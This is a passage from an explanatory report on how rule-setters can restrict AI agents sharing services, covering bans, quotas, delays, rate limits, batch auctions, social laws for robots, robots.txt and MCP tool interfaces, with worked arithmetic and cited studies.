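| Both choose b | 1 each |
| Only one chooses b | 5 for that player, nothing for the other |
| One chooses a, the other c | 2 each |
| Both choose a, or both choose c | Nothing |

Action b corresponds to the connector. It gives a player more than a or c whatever the other player does, so both players choose it and get 1 each. If a rule bans b, then in every pure equilibrium one player chooses a and the other chooses c, and each gets 2. By Oesterle and Sharon's measure, the ban raises welfare in the worst equilibrium from 2 to 4.

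But the players still have to choose different actions, and the rule doesn't specify who should take which. If each tosses a coin, they choose the same action half the time and get 0, so their average payoff is 1, the same as before the ban. Tossing a coin is also an equilibrium, because a player facing a coin-tosser gets an average of 1 from either action. So if the rule-setter counts equilibria with random choices, the ban does not raise the worst-equilibrium welfare (author's arithmetic). If the players are two copies of the same model, with the same information and reasoning, they may always choose the same action and get 0.

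In a large group, random choice works much better. If each of the 4,000 agents tossed a coin after losing the connector, they would split almost evenly between the two shared services, and the average job would take about 65.005 seconds. The danger is that they all choose the same service, which would make every job slower than with the connector. The average would exceed the connector's 80 seconds only if more than about 93 per cent of them made the same choice (author's arithmetic).

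This has happened in an experiment. The road study by Ezaki and colleagues gave agents two equally good roads, much as a ban on the connector would leave two equally good ways of working. When populations of 50 agents running on GPT-5.4-mini received a daily tip naming the road that had been less crowded the day before, their trips averaged 64 minutes, close to the 60 minutes of an even split. When the researchers added a sentence warning that many drivers were expected to see the same information and switch to that road, the average rose to 95 minutes. About 96 per cent of the agents stayed on the same road, apparently because they expected the others to move to the empty one. This happened in all ten runs, and no population had returned to a more even split by round 100. The same imbalance among the 4,000 agents would make the average job take about 82 seconds (author's arithmetic), so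 the ban would have made jobs slightly slower.

People reacted differently from the GPT agents. In 12 groups of 20 people, trips averaged about 62 minutes whether they saw plain travel times or the tip with the warning. Some people usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, so their choices roughly balanced. Among the GPT agents, also in groups of 20, 98 out of 100 followed the tip with the warning in fewer than a tenth of rounds.

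The effect also varied between models. The warning added only about three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither locked onto one road. With the warning, GPT-5.4-mini's average fell from 91.5 minutes to between 70 and 75 when it was allowed to reason before answering. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, locked onto one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning, and averaged 92 minutes. A rule-setter therefore cannot assume that better models will spread out on their own, and a ban that works today may fail after the agents' developer updates the model.

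The study may have made herding more likely than it would be on a real service, because every prompt asked the agents to consider how others might react to the same information, and no experiment combined different AI models in one population. Still, many real agents run on a few shared models, and their deployers may well tell them to anticipate congestion.

How a rule-setter announces a ban can matter a lot. Ezaki and colleagues also tried giving the tip and warning to only some of the agents in groups of 20, while the others saw only travel times. Varying what the agents knew worked better than telling them all to be careful. Trips averaged 71 minutes when no agent received the warning, 65 when five did and 95 when all 20 did.

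A simple solution for the 4,000 agents would be to publish an assignment along with the ban, for example by telling agents with odd account numbers to use the shared extraction service and the rest to use the shared checking service. The even split is an equilibrium, so no agent would gain by ignoring its assignment as long as the others followed theirs. Only the ban on the connector would therefore need enforcement.

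### When the payoffs are unknown

A platform's operator can usually see what agents do on it, but not how much each result is worth to the agents' users. Pernpeintner (2021), in *Toward a Self-Learning Governance Loop for Competitive Multi-Attribute MAS*, proposes a method that works without those values. The rule-setter only has to rate how undesirable each state of the system is.

The method counts how often each agent has taken each action in the current state and uses these frequencies as the probabilities of its next action. It multiplies the probability of each combination of actions by the loss in the state that would follow, then sums the results to get an expected loss. If this is above a chosen threshold, the method removes the action that contributes most to it and repeats the calculation until the expected loss is low enough. Agents can always do nothing, so they always have at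 least one permitted action.

Pernpeintner tested this in a simulated smart home, where agents could change the window, blinds, heating, light and alarm. The rule-setter wanted the heating off whenever the window was open. Without restrictions, the agents broke this rule about 25 per cent of the time. Restrictions reduced violations substantially, and the method needed fewer restrictions as it learned what the agents tended to do. *Self-Learning Restriction-Based Governance of Multi-Agent Systems* (Oesterle, 2024), a longer account of the same tests, reports that the benefit tended to shrink as the number of agents rose from two to five.

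The method fails to account for what an agent will do in place of a deleted action. Suppose an agent does nothing 40 per cent of the time and takes each of two harmful actions 30 per cent of the time. If the threshold is 30 per cent, the method deletes one harmful action and stops because the other accounts for 30 per cent. But if the relative odds of the agent's remaining choices stay the same, as Oesterle assumes, it will then take the other harmful action about 43 per cent of the time (author's arithmetic). The rule-setter can correct this by recalculating the probabilities after each deletion.

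Agents that change their strategy are harder to allow for. The agents in the smart home followed fixed, randomly generated habits, so the test does not show what happens when agents look for ways around a rule. Removing the connector works only because agents then choose differently, and their past behaviour is little help in predicting how they will split between the two services. The method also bans different actions for different agents. Its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of agents. With six actions each, going from five agents to ten multiplies the number of steps by about 31,000 (author's arithmetic), so the method cannot be used for thousands of agents without major changes.

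### Restrictions that change with the situation

A program can also learn the restrictions by trial and error. In *Self-Learning Governance of Black-Box Multi-Agent Systems*, Oesterle, Bartelt and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward. At each step, their program used the state of the system and what each agent could observe to select which actions to allow. Agents that observed the same thing always got the same options.

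The agents played a game in which they sat in a circle, saw only their immediate neighbours, and had to agree on a card. The program earned a reward only when they all played the same card. With five agents and three cards, the agents did well even without restrictions. With 15 agents and seven cards, they never all agreed unless the program restricted them. With 20 agents and ten cards, restricted agents that were also rewarded for agreeing with their neighbours reached full agreement in more than 15 per cent of steps in four of the ten runs. In those runs, the program left the agents about half of their actions. Agents without restrictions never succeeded at this size, and neither did a version that Oesterle and colleagues call full control.

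They conclude that restricting the agents while leaving them some freedom works better than either extreme. The comparison with full control is hard to interpret, though, because the agents in that version received a reward only when they all agreed. They therefore had less feedback as well as less freedom, and either could explain their failure. The agents and the program also had the same goal, whereas in a Braess-like loss each agent has a reason to choose the harmful option. Every run took five million steps, so a program like this would need to learn in a good simulation before controlling a live service.

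A restriction that depends on the situation can be useful even if nobody learns it automatically. In their traffic study, Oesterle and colleagues combined two Braess networks so that the networks shared some roads. The table shows travel times when most drivers go from point 0 to point 3 and when most go from A to B.

| Links closed | Most drivers go from 0 to 3 | Most drivers go from A to B |
|---|---|---|
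| None | 17 | 25 |
| 1–2 only | 15 | 26 |
| 0–2 only | 17 | 25 |
| Both | 18 | 24 |

No fixed closure is best for both patterns of demand. Closing only the link between points 1 and 2 saves two units of time when most drivers go from 0 to 3 but adds one when most go from A to B. A rule-setter who can see the demand can adjust the closure to match it, as with the daytime-only ban on the connector.

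Oesterle and colleagues then simulated individual vehicles and compared closures to tolls that changed with the traffic. Both reduced travel times by similar amounts, but the closures treated drivers more equally. The simulations used closures already known to be suitable, so they are evidence that changing restrictions can work, but they provide little evidence about how easily a rule-setter could find suitable ones.

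### Why the best restriction is hard to find

In a large network, finding the best set of closures may be impossible in practice. Oesterle and colleagues cite a proof by the computer scientist Tim Roughgarden that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm for networks with n junctions can guarantee a travel time less than n/2 times the travel time under the best closures. For a network with 20 junctions, that limit is ten times. P = NP would mean that a computer could quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check, which most computer scientists doubt.

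This worst-case result cannot apply to networks where delays rise in a straight line with traffic, as in the invoice example. In such networks, total travel time in equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the total under perfect coordination. Closing nothing is therefore within a factor of 4/3 of the best result, and the best closures can cut travel time by at most a quarter. In the invoice example, banning the connector cuts it by 19 per cent (author's arithmetic). When delays rise more steeply, as they may on a server close to its capacity, the loss from uncoordinated choices can be much larger, and so can the loss from missing the best restriction.

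In a small system, a rule-setter could simulate every option. A service with ten optional functions, for example, has only 1,024 possible combinations of them. The Boston road map that Youn and colleagues used has 246 links and more than 10⁷⁴ combinations (author's arithmetic). *Efficient networks take work* (McCahill, 2018) describes a practical shortcut for networks of this size, which is to simulate removing one or two links at a time and see how total travel time changes at different levels of demand. For the Boston map, that would take about 30,000 simulations at each level of demand (author's arithmetic).

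Pairs of closures are worth testing because two closures can help together when neither helps alone. For example, when most drivers in the combined Braess network go from A to B, closing either link alone leaves travel times the same or makes them longer, but closing both shortens them. A search of single closures only would have missed this, and a search of pairs could likewise miss a useful set of three.

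The rule about worst equilibria can shorten the search, because the rule-setter can skip any set of closures that includes no link used in the worst equilibrium. The choice of traffic level also matters. According to Oesterle's review of the research, large random networks are very likely to show the paradox at some carefully chosen traffic level, but much less likely to show it at a random one. A search at one typical level may therefore find nothing worth removing, even if a restriction would help at busier times.

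## Limiting how often and how fast agents act

A restriction can limit the use of an option without removing it. A rule-setter who wants to reduce use of the connector can cap the number of agents that use it at once, or leave it open to everyone and make each user wait. These two limits have very different effects.

### A quota on the connector

Suppose a quota lets q of the 4,000 agents use the connector at a time, and the others split evenly between the two old ways of working. Each shared service then has 2,000 + q/2 users and takes 20 + q/200 seconds. An agent with the connector uses both services, which takes 40 + q/100 seconds. An agent without it uses one service and the local tool, which takes 65 + q/200 seconds. The average time is lowest with a quota of 500, when agents with the connector take 45 seconds and those without it take 67.5. The average is then 64.7 seconds, compared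 with 65 under a ban (author's arithmetic).

The 500 agents inside the quota get all of the gain, while the other 3,500 are each 2.5 seconds slower than under a ban. Rotating the quota shares the gain. If every agent gets the connector for one job in eight, its eight jobs take 45 + 7 × 67.5 = 517.5 seconds, compared with 520 under a ban (author's arithmetic). A saving of 2.5 seconds over eight jobs may not justify running a rota.

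At other loads, a quota can do much better. With n agents and a quota of q, the total time for all jobs is

(n + q)²/200 + 45(n − q)

which is lowest when q = 4,500 − n. With 3,000 agents, for whom a ban makes no difference, a quota of 1,500 cuts the average from 60 seconds to about 56. A fixed quota also does less damage than a ban when the load falls. With 2,000 agents, a quota of 500 gives an average of 49 seconds, compared with 55 under a ban and 40 with no limit (author's arithmetic).

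The rota has to control when agents use the connector as well as how often. Suppose each of the 4,000 agents may use it for one job in eight, and they all choose the same job. That job takes 80 seconds and the other seven take 65 each, so the average is 66.9 seconds (author's arithmetic), which is worse than the 65 seconds under a ban.

### A delay on the connector

Now suppose that every agent may use the connector, but only after waiting t seconds. If all 4,000 use it, each needs 80 + t seconds. An agent that went back to the local tool for one step would need 85. With a delay of less than 5 seconds, therefore, nobody leaves, and the wait simply adds to everyone's time. With a longer delay, agents leave until both ways of working take equally long:

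40 + q/100 + t = 65 + q/200

This gives q = 5,000 − 200t agents on the connector, and every agent needs 90 − t seconds. The table shows the results (author's arithmetic).

| Delay in seconds | Agents using the connector | Seconds for every agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 80 |
| 5 | 4,000 | 85 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 80 |
| 15 | 2,000 | 75 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 70 |
| 25 or more | 0 | 65 |

A short delay is worse than none because it slows every agent without changing what any of them does. The delay only starts to help above 10 seconds. A rule-setter who tried 5 seconds as a cautious first step would see times rise from 80 to 85 seconds, and might wrongly conclude that the connector should stay unrestricted.

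Here, a delay can do no better than a ban, however long it is. At 22.5 seconds, 500 agents use the connector, as under the best quota, but everyone needs 67.5 seconds because the delay uses up the time that the connector would have saved those 500 agents (author's arithmetic). Colombo and Holden study a road network of the same shape, under slightly different assumptions about how roads slow down. They prove that with the right speed limit on the new road, the drivers' equilibrium is also the best split of traffic possible under that limit, counting the time that drivers lose to it. In the invoice example, the equilibrium is the best split in this sense only at delays of 25 seconds or more, when nobody uses the connector (author's arithmetic).

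Whether a light delay backfires depends on the load. With 6,000 agents, some have gone back to the local tool, so any delay makes more of them switch back, and a 5-second delay cuts everyone's time from 90 seconds to 85. A loose quota is safer on average. With 4,000 agents, even a quota of 3,000 reduces the average from 80 seconds to 72.5, but a quota above 3,000 leaves the agents outside it slower than with no limit (author's arithmetic).

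### Permits that refill

Online services often limit each client's requests separately, using a method called a token bucket. Each client has a bucket that holds up to b permits and gains r permits per second. Each request uses one permit, and requests wait or fail when the bucket is empty. The client can therefore make at most b + rT requests in any period of T seconds. If the bucket holds ten permits and gains one per second, the client can make up to ten requests at once and no more than 70 in a minute (author's arithmetic).

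A token bucket stops a single client from overusing a service for long, but many clients can still overload the service together, since 4,000 full buckets of ten permits allow 40,000 requests in the same second. It also would not prevent the loss from the connector. Each agent needs the connector only once per job, so a limit of ten uses a minute would never affect the agents, and all 4,000 jobs would still take 80 seconds.

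A single bucket for the whole connector would work better. To keep about 500 agents on it, each for 45 seconds, the bucket would need to release about 11 permits a second. But if jobs started to take 60 seconds, the same rate would put about 667 agents on the connector (author's arithmetic).

### Caps on simultaneous requests

A concurrency quota avoids this problem by counting the requests in progress. The service admits a request if fewer than a set number are running, and otherwise makes it wait until one finishes. With a cap of five and requests that take two seconds each, the service can handle 150 requests a minute. If it slows down and each request takes four seconds, that rate falls to 75 a minute without a change to the cap (author's arithmetic).

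A concurrency quota is useful when a service breaks down under too many simultaneous requests. In April 2026, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (*HiveMind*, 2026) started 11 coding agents that shared one API key, the code that identifies a customer to an online service. Three agents failed with connection errors after each had used about 45,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. Agyemang and colleagues believe that all 11 agents would have succeeded if started five seconds apart. That is plausible, but the evidence is a single incident.

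HiveMind is a program that sits between the agents and the model provider and combines a concurrency quota with several other limits. Its developers tested it mainly on a simulated server. In tests with 10 to 50 agents, 73 to 100 per cent of the agents failed without HiveMind and 0 to 18 per cent failed with it. The comparison probably overstates HiveMind's benefit, because the agents without it appear to have given up as soon as the server refused a request, while many real programs would retry. On two real servers running small local models, all ten agents finished with or without HiveMind, because those servers queue requests themselves.

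Automatic retries mattered more than the quota. With the quota as the only protection, nine of 11 agents failed. Seven failed with everything except automatic retries, and none failed with everything except the quota. The full program lost two agents in one test of this scenario and none in another, so differences of one or two agents mean little, but the effect of retries is too large to dismiss as that kind of variation.

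A concurrency quota also applies equally to urgent and trivial requests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends prioritizing tasks that a user is waiting for over background work, and rejecting new tasks when the queue is full instead of letting them wait indefinitely.

Where the quota is applied affects which agents it disadvantages. If the rule-setter capped each shared service at 2,250 users instead of capping the connector, the average time could still be 64.7 seconds. But the same 2,250 agents might get places on both services and finish in 45 seconds, while the other 1,750 would have to do both steps locally and take 90 seconds (author's arithmetic).

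### Random waits before trying again

If a service refuses ten agents at the same moment and each tries again exactly one second later, all ten arrive together and the service may refuse them again. Engineers call this a thundering herd. The usual remedy is to make each agent wait longer after every failure and to add a random amount to the wait. In HiveMind, the wait before retry number k is

min(d_max, d_base × 2ᵏ + U)

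where U is a random number between zero and d_base. With a base of one second, an agent waits between two and three seconds at k = 1 and between eight and nine at k = 3.

The random part of this formula spreads the waits over only one second, even as they grow longer, so 4,000 agents refused together would all retry within one second of one another. Once the wait reaches its maximum, d_max, the random part disappears and they retry at the same instant. If each agent instead chose its whole wait at random between zero and eight seconds, about 500 would retry each second (author's arithmetic). The bunching matters less in HiveMind because all retries pass through the concurrency quota, but independent agents using the same formula would not have that protection.

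Random timing can also stop agents from moving back and forth together, as nearly all of them did in one of the road experiments by Ezaki and colleagues. Suppose that after a ban on the connector, 3,000 agents use one shared service and 1,000 use the other. If all 3,000 react at once, the other service becomes overcrowded. If each has a one-in-twenty chance of reconsidering in any round, about 150 switch in the first round, and the two services are nearly even after eight rounds (author's arithmetic).

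Changing when agents retry does not make up for a lack of capacity. If agents send 60 requests a second to a service that can handle 50, the backlog grows by 10 a second. Random waits do not prevent a Braess-like loss either, since an agent that has finished waiting still gains by using the connector.

### Adjusting the limit automatically

The right quota changes with the load and the service's capacity, and whoever sets it may know neither. Computers sharing an internet connection of unknown capacity have the same problem. They raise their sending rate slowly and cut it sharply at the first sign of congestion, a rule called additive increase, multiplicative decrease. HiveMind uses this rule for its concurrency quota. By default, it adds 0.5 to the quota when responses arrive within a target time, and halves the quota when they are too slow or a request fails. After an error at a quota of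 eight, the quota drops to four and needs eight intervals of on-time responses to recover (author's arithmetic).

When several senders each follow the rule, their shares also become more equal. Suppose a service can handle ten requests at a time, and one agent has eight in progress while another has two. If each adds one, the total of 12 exceeds the limit, so both halve their number, to 4.5 and 1.5. The gap has shrunk from six to three. Later increases leave it unchanged, and each later cut halves it again (author's arithmetic). This works only if every sender backs off, because one that never does can take whatever capacity the others give up.

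The rule prevents overload when capacity is unknown, but it needs a signal that a Braess-like loss may not provide. When all 4,000 agents use the connector, each service takes 40 seconds, which is normal at that load, and no request fails. A limit that reacted only to errors would therefore never tighten.

A target response time can solve this if the rule-setter bases it on the agents' alternative, which here is a local tool that takes 45 seconds. When a shared service has n users, an extra user's job takes about n/100 seconds and adds about the same amount in total to the other users' jobs. These two times add up to more than 45 seconds once the service takes more than 22.5 seconds, so the target should be 22.5 seconds.

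With this target, the quota on the connector would climb to about 500, drop to about 250 and climb again. The average job would take 64.7 to 64.8 seconds, always slightly less than under a ban. If the number of agents fell to 3,000, the quota would climb to about 1,500 before each cut, and with 2,000 agents it would admit all of them (author's arithmetic). So this rule, unlike a permanent ban, would not have to be switched off at night.

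### Why request counts fit AI agents badly

An agent can send far more requests than a person in the same time. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), on defending agents against attacks that exhaust their resources, limits a single task to 100 language model calls, 400 tool calls and 35 minutes. If 4,000 agents each reached the tool limit on one task, they would make 1.6 million tool calls (author's arithmetic). A limit designed for people would block many ordinary agent tasks, but loosening it enough for agents would allow huge bursts whenever many of them started together.

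Refusing a request can also make an agent lose its earlier work, which is much worse than a short delay. According to Agyemang and colleagues, a coding session may use 50,000 to 500,000 tokens over dozens of calls, each of which depends on the one before. If a call fails partway through, the agent usually cannot recover. So it is better to limit how many tasks start than to refuse requests from tasks that are nearly finished.

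No single service receives all the calls in a task that uses many services. If an agent caught in a loop spreads 400 calls evenly over 20 services, each receives only 20 (author's arithmetic), which may look harmless. The calls have to be counted at a point they all pass through. *Bounded Autonomy* does this with a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools.

Limits are also harder to set when one deployer runs many agents. If each agent has its own allowance, the deployer can get more capacity by starting more agents, but if the agents share one allowance, they compete for it. HiveMind assumes by default that Anthropic allows 50 requests a minute, so a deployer with 50 agents would have one request a minute for each (author's arithmetic). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends a shared token bucket for all agents that use the same key, which gives the deployer a reason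 to coordinate them. In *From Debate to Equilibrium* (2025), for example, four language models work on the same problem, and a common queue sends their requests in small groups and keeps a running count of tokens. A shared allowance still fails if the deployer can open accounts under several names.

Requests also differ greatly in the resources they use, so a service may do better to limit what agents consume. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calculates a task's cost by adding up the price of the tokens in every model call and the price of every tool call. HiveMind gives each agent a token budget, warns it at 85 per cent, and saves its work and stops it at 100 per cent. Such a budget limits waste, but it would not keep agents off the connector, which uses few resources and makes each agent's own job faster.

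### Batches and the race to be first

Agents can also lose by competing on speed. If a service handles requests one at a time in order of arrival, the first agent to ask gets the cheap seat or the last table, even if it is ahead by only a millionth of a second. Suppose ten equally fast deployers compete for bargains worth $100 a day, so each wins $10 a day on average. Then a faster connection goes on sale for $4 a day, and a deployer without it wins nothing once others have it. All ten buy it, so they are equally fast again, but each now keeps only $6 a day (author's arithmetic). The loss is Braess-like because adding an option, the faster connection, leaves every deployer worse off.

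Batching removes the reason to buy speed without banning fast agents. The service collects all requests that arrive within a set interval, treats them as simultaneous, and uses a price or a lottery to choose between them. Batching does not reduce the number of requests or add capacity, and requests wait half an interval on average. Agents would still use the connector, because they use it to finish their own jobs sooner, not to beat one another. If the connector were banned, though, batching would let the operator see many requests before allocating any, so it could split the agents evenly between the two shared services.

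Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, proposed that stock exchanges, where computers already compete in this way, process orders in batches. Most exchanges process orders one at a time as they arrive. A market maker, a trader that continuously offers to buy and sell a share, might offer it at 100 just before public news makes it worth 101. The market maker then tries to correct its price while other traders try to buy at the old one. If the market maker is one of ten equally fast traders, there is a 90 per cent chance that another trader gets there first. Market makers cover these losses by charging everyone more to trade, and all the traders spend money on speed.

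Budish and colleagues suggest instead holding auctions at fixed intervals, such as every tenth of a second, with one price for all trades in the batch. A trader who is 5 microseconds (millionths of a second) faster than the others then benefits only if the news arrives in a particular 5-microsecond window of that interval, which happens about once in 20,000 times (author's arithmetic). The rest of the time, traders have to compete on price.

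### What happened on stock exchanges

*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured these races using nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange in 2015. Earlier studies had data only on the winners, but these messages also included the losers' failed attempts. Traders raced about 537 times a day in the shares of each of the 100 largest companies. The winner was typically 5 to 10 microseconds ahead, and the average race was worth about £2.

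These small sums add up, because about 22 per cent of the trading volume in these shares took place in races. Six firms won 82 per cent of the races. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would reduce the cost of trading by 17 per cent, and that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets. These figures support the argument that processing orders one at a time is expensive, but they are not evidence of what happens when an exchange processes orders in batches.

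Taiwan provides evidence on that question from a change in the opposite direction. The Taiwan Stock Exchange held an auction every five seconds until 23 March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. According to the Taipei Times (2020), the exchange expected the switch to make trading more efficient and give traders more information in advance. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared the 100 largest Taiwanese shares with similar shares in South Korea, where the early pandemic had been similar. After the switch, market makers' losses to traders who reacted first rose by 36.4 per cent. The part of the trading cost that covers market makers' other expenses and profits fell by 10.9 per cent, so the overall cost of trading rose by only 5.1 per cent. For the least traded third of the shares, the two effects cancelled out.

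Citadel Securities (2022), in *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction*, reports the opposite result from the same switch, with trading costs falling and the number of shares on offer at posted prices more than doubling. Citadel Securities is a market maker with a commercial interest in how exchanges work. The study by Indriawan and colleagues also has weaknesses, because the switch came at the start of the pandemic and they had to estimate prices during the auction period from the orders left over after each auction. They left February, March and April 2020 out of their main comparison, and including those months did not change the result.

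The five-second auctions in Taiwan were 50 times as long as those Budish and colleagues proposed (author's arithmetic). Market makers may have had higher costs under the old system because they could adjust their holdings only every five seconds. Even if the reported figures are right, shorter auctions might avoid most of these costs and still protect market makers from faster traders.

The switch also increased trading activity. The Taiwan Stock Exchange reports in *Future work plans of the TWSE* (2021) that orders rose by nearly 50 per cent, although 2020 was a boom year for the market and would have brought more orders anyway. Indriawan and colleagues attribute to the switch a 5.8 per cent rise in trading volume, which probably came from extra races. Exchanges earn fees on volume, which may explain why few have adopted batch auctions. By late 2021, only one US exchange operator, Cboe,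 had permission to hold them, and it planned to run them alongside continuous trading.

Some exchanges have proposed speed bumps, which hold orders for a moment before processing them. A speed bump that delays all orders equally has the same weakness as a light delay on the connector, because the fastest trader still wins. To protect market makers, a speed bump has to delay the traders who want to accept a posted price but not the market maker who wants to correct it. Aquilina and colleagues list five speed bump proposals made between 2015 and 2019, and find no broad agreement on what regulators should do about high-speed trading.

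### From trading firms to AI agents

The argument for batches applies to AI agents wherever they race for the same scarce item, such as a concert ticket or a discounted flight. In a letter to the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, Budish, Cramton and Shim add that continuous markets are designed as if computers were infinitely fast, while batches allow for the time real computers need. This matters even more for language models, which often take seconds to respond.

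This slowness also makes batches of a tenth of a second too short for agents. An agent that needs four seconds longer than its rival would always miss the rival's batch. With one-minute batches, it would miss it only about one time in 15, but requests would wait 30 seconds on average (author's arithmetic). That wait is acceptable for concert tickets that go on sale months ahead, but not for an agent that has to make dozens of calls in sequence.

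Stock exchanges can also choose between requests in a batch more easily, because every share of a company is the same and has a price. Many services that agents use have fixed prices or none, so they would need a lottery, which gives a deployer a reason to enter as many agents as possible. The service would then have to limit each deployer to one entry, which requires knowing which agents belong to which deployer.

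## Prohibiting actions and building shared interfaces

When a rule prohibits an action instead of limiting its rate, agents need another way to reach their goals, and whoever sets the rule has to check that one exists. Computer scientists studied this problem in the 1990s, using robots as their example.

### Traffic laws for robots

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) considers many mobile robots in one building, each with its own programmer. No single programmer can plan every robot's path, since robots come and go. If the robots negotiated whenever two met, they might have to stop at every step. A social law prevents most conflicts in advance. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, no two robots collide head-on, so they don't need to negotiate.

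In the paper's test case, robots move on an n-by-n grid. At each time step, a robot can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring point. Two robots collide if they are at the same point. Restarting after a stop takes extra time and energy.

The simplest law makes all the robots move constantly, at the same speed, along one winding loop that passes through every point, so they never collide. But on a grid of 100 by 100 points, a robot has to travel almost 10,000 steps to reach the point just behind it (author's arithmetic).

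A better law is possible if robots can detect others one point away. Robots travel on a coarser grid of one-way roads laid over the original grid, with neighbouring roads running in opposite directions. At a junction, the robot that arrives first goes first. A robot may turn only a few times before it leaves the roads and enters the block containing its destination. There it follows a prescribed route with compulsory waits, but has some choice of path on the stretch where it visits its destination.

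Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that no robots collide under this law, and that a trip that would take t steps on an empty grid takes at most about t + 2n. A trip of n steps can therefore take about three times as long. The extra energy is negligible on long trips, because a waiting robot can switch off its engine. The proof holds only if the number of robots grows no faster than the square root of n. For up to n robots, a stricter law brings every robot to its goal within 4n steps, or 400 on the 100-by-100 grid (author's arithmetic), but a robot with several errands may have to go round more than once.

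### Finding a law that lets agents reach their goals

Shoham and Tennenholtz then define a social law for agents in general as a list of actions, each with a condition under which agents may not take it. The designer also picks the "focal states", which are the states that agents may need to reach. A law is useful if an agent can get from any focal state to any other by a permitted plan that is certain to work as long as the other agents obey the law. A law that forbade all movement would prevent every collision, but it would not be useful because agents could not get from one focal state to another.

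In *Artificial Social Systems*, Moses and Tennenholtz describe the "golden mean" problem of prohibiting enough that agents don't get in one another's way, while leaving them able to reach their goals. The balance is hard to find because each prohibition takes away some of an agent's own plans but also makes the other agents more predictable, so some plans that used to be unsafe now work.

Finding a useful law, or showing that none exists, is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. It is still NP-complete if agents have only a few options in each state. With that limit on options, the problem becomes tractable if the number of focal states is also fixed, plans pass through a predictable sequence of states, and plans are short. If any of these three further conditions fails, the problem is NP-complete again. It is also tractable if an agent's state consists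 of a modest number of components, such as a robot's location and arm position, and only a few laws affect each component.

Designing a law can still be practical even though the problem is NP-complete. Moses and Tennenholtz point out that a computer can quickly check a proposed law together with the agents' plans, and that designers can do this work before the system starts. The operator of a service can therefore draft a list of prohibitions, check whether agents can still finish every kind of job, and revise the list if they cannot.

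### Obedient robots and selfish agents

Social laws of this kind solve a different problem from Braess's. Without traffic laws, one robot may block another from reaching its goal at all. In the invoice example, every agent finishes its job with or without the connector, so even having no law counts as useful.

Moses and Tennenholtz also give a version with payoffs, in which the designer looks at what an agent can guarantee itself whatever permitted actions the others choose. By this measure, banning the connector makes the 4,000 agents worse off, because the best finishing time each can guarantee itself rises from 80 seconds to 85. Without the connector, all the other agents might choose the same shared service. A law that banned the connector and also assigned half the agents to each service would guarantee everyone 65 seconds (author's arithmetic). The measure therefore reflects the danger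 of herding after a ban but not the Braess-like loss itself, because it does not depend on which actions agents have a reason to choose.

Shoham and Tennenholtz also assume that every agent obeys, and they list disobedience as an open question. A rule like keeping right hardly needs this assumption, since a robot that drives on the left is likely to crash. But a ban on the connector depends on it, because each agent would gain by breaking the ban.

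### Written rules and missing functions

A rule-setter can prohibit an action by writing a rule for agents to follow, for example in their instructions or a service's terms of use. Many websites use a robots.txt file to state which automated visitors may fetch which pages. The rule-setter can instead use technical prevention, also known as regimentation, by offering an interface through which agents cannot express the action.

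A written rule can cover every route to an action, including routes the rule-setter has not thought of, but it works only if agents read and obey it. Technical prevention doesn't rely on agents obeying, but it covers only the interface where the rule-setter applies it.

Some prohibitions can be stated but not technically enforced. Content Signals, a recent addition to robots.txt, lets a site declare separately whether AI developers may train on its content, whether AI systems may use it to answer questions, and whether it may appear in search results. A site could accept search but prohibit training, for instance, but it has no control over how a page is used after sending it.

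When a site uses both methods, they may contradict each other. In September 2026, the website veda.ng published a census of 50,000 domains, of which 21,881 had a robots.txt file that permitted AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI systems. The servers at 21.1 per cent of these domains refused the same crawlers anyway. The census ran from a single network location, and firewalls treat networks differently, so the share may differ elsewhere. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) tested 555 online shops and reports that the written rules at only four barred its openly declared agent. However, 63 shops refused the request for robots.txt itself, so the agent could not read the rules it was supposed to follow.

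### One request through a tool interface

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a table for four on Friday evening. The agent could hold tables at three restaurants while the user decides. If every agent does this, most held tables go unused and everyone finds the restaurants full. A booking platform can limit such holds at several points in its interface.

Many agents reach services of this kind through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to tools. A service runs an MCP server, a program that offers tools such as "search for tables". Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes how agents find and call these tools.

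The agent's software first requests the server's tool list, which gives each tool's name, description and inputs. The platform could offer tools for searching and booking but none for holding a table. A call to a missing tool returns an error. Leaving out the hold tool ends the multiple holds but also prevents users from holding one table while they decide, so the platform may prefer to keep the tool and restrict how agents use it.

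The request can also carry credentials that record what the user has authorized, called the permission scope. An agent permitted only to search might not see the booking tool. However, under the July 2026 version of the protocol, the tool list must not change because of earlier requests on the same connection. The platform therefore cannot hide the hold tool after an agent's first hold and must refuse the second call instead.

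The list may change, so the connector's operator could remove it from the list every morning and restore it at night. Agents' software may keep a copy of the list (for five minutes in the specification's example), so the server would also have to refuse calls from agents with an old copy.

Each tool has an input schema, a description of the values it accepts. The hold tool could accept a single restaurant and a duration of at most ten minutes. If the agent asks for an hour, the server can return an error that explains the limit, which helps the agent correct its request. The same mechanism could have enforced a cap of 4 teraflops per request in the shared computing experiment by Huang and colleagues.

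The platform can also enforce the order of steps. In the specification's example, a tool that creates a shopping basket returns an identifier, and the tool that adds an item requires that identifier. A booking tool could likewise require the identifier of a current hold. The protocol treats the identifier as ordinary text, so the server has to check that it is valid and belongs to the user. If the server keeps its own record of holds, it can also refuse to give an account a second hold for the same evening.

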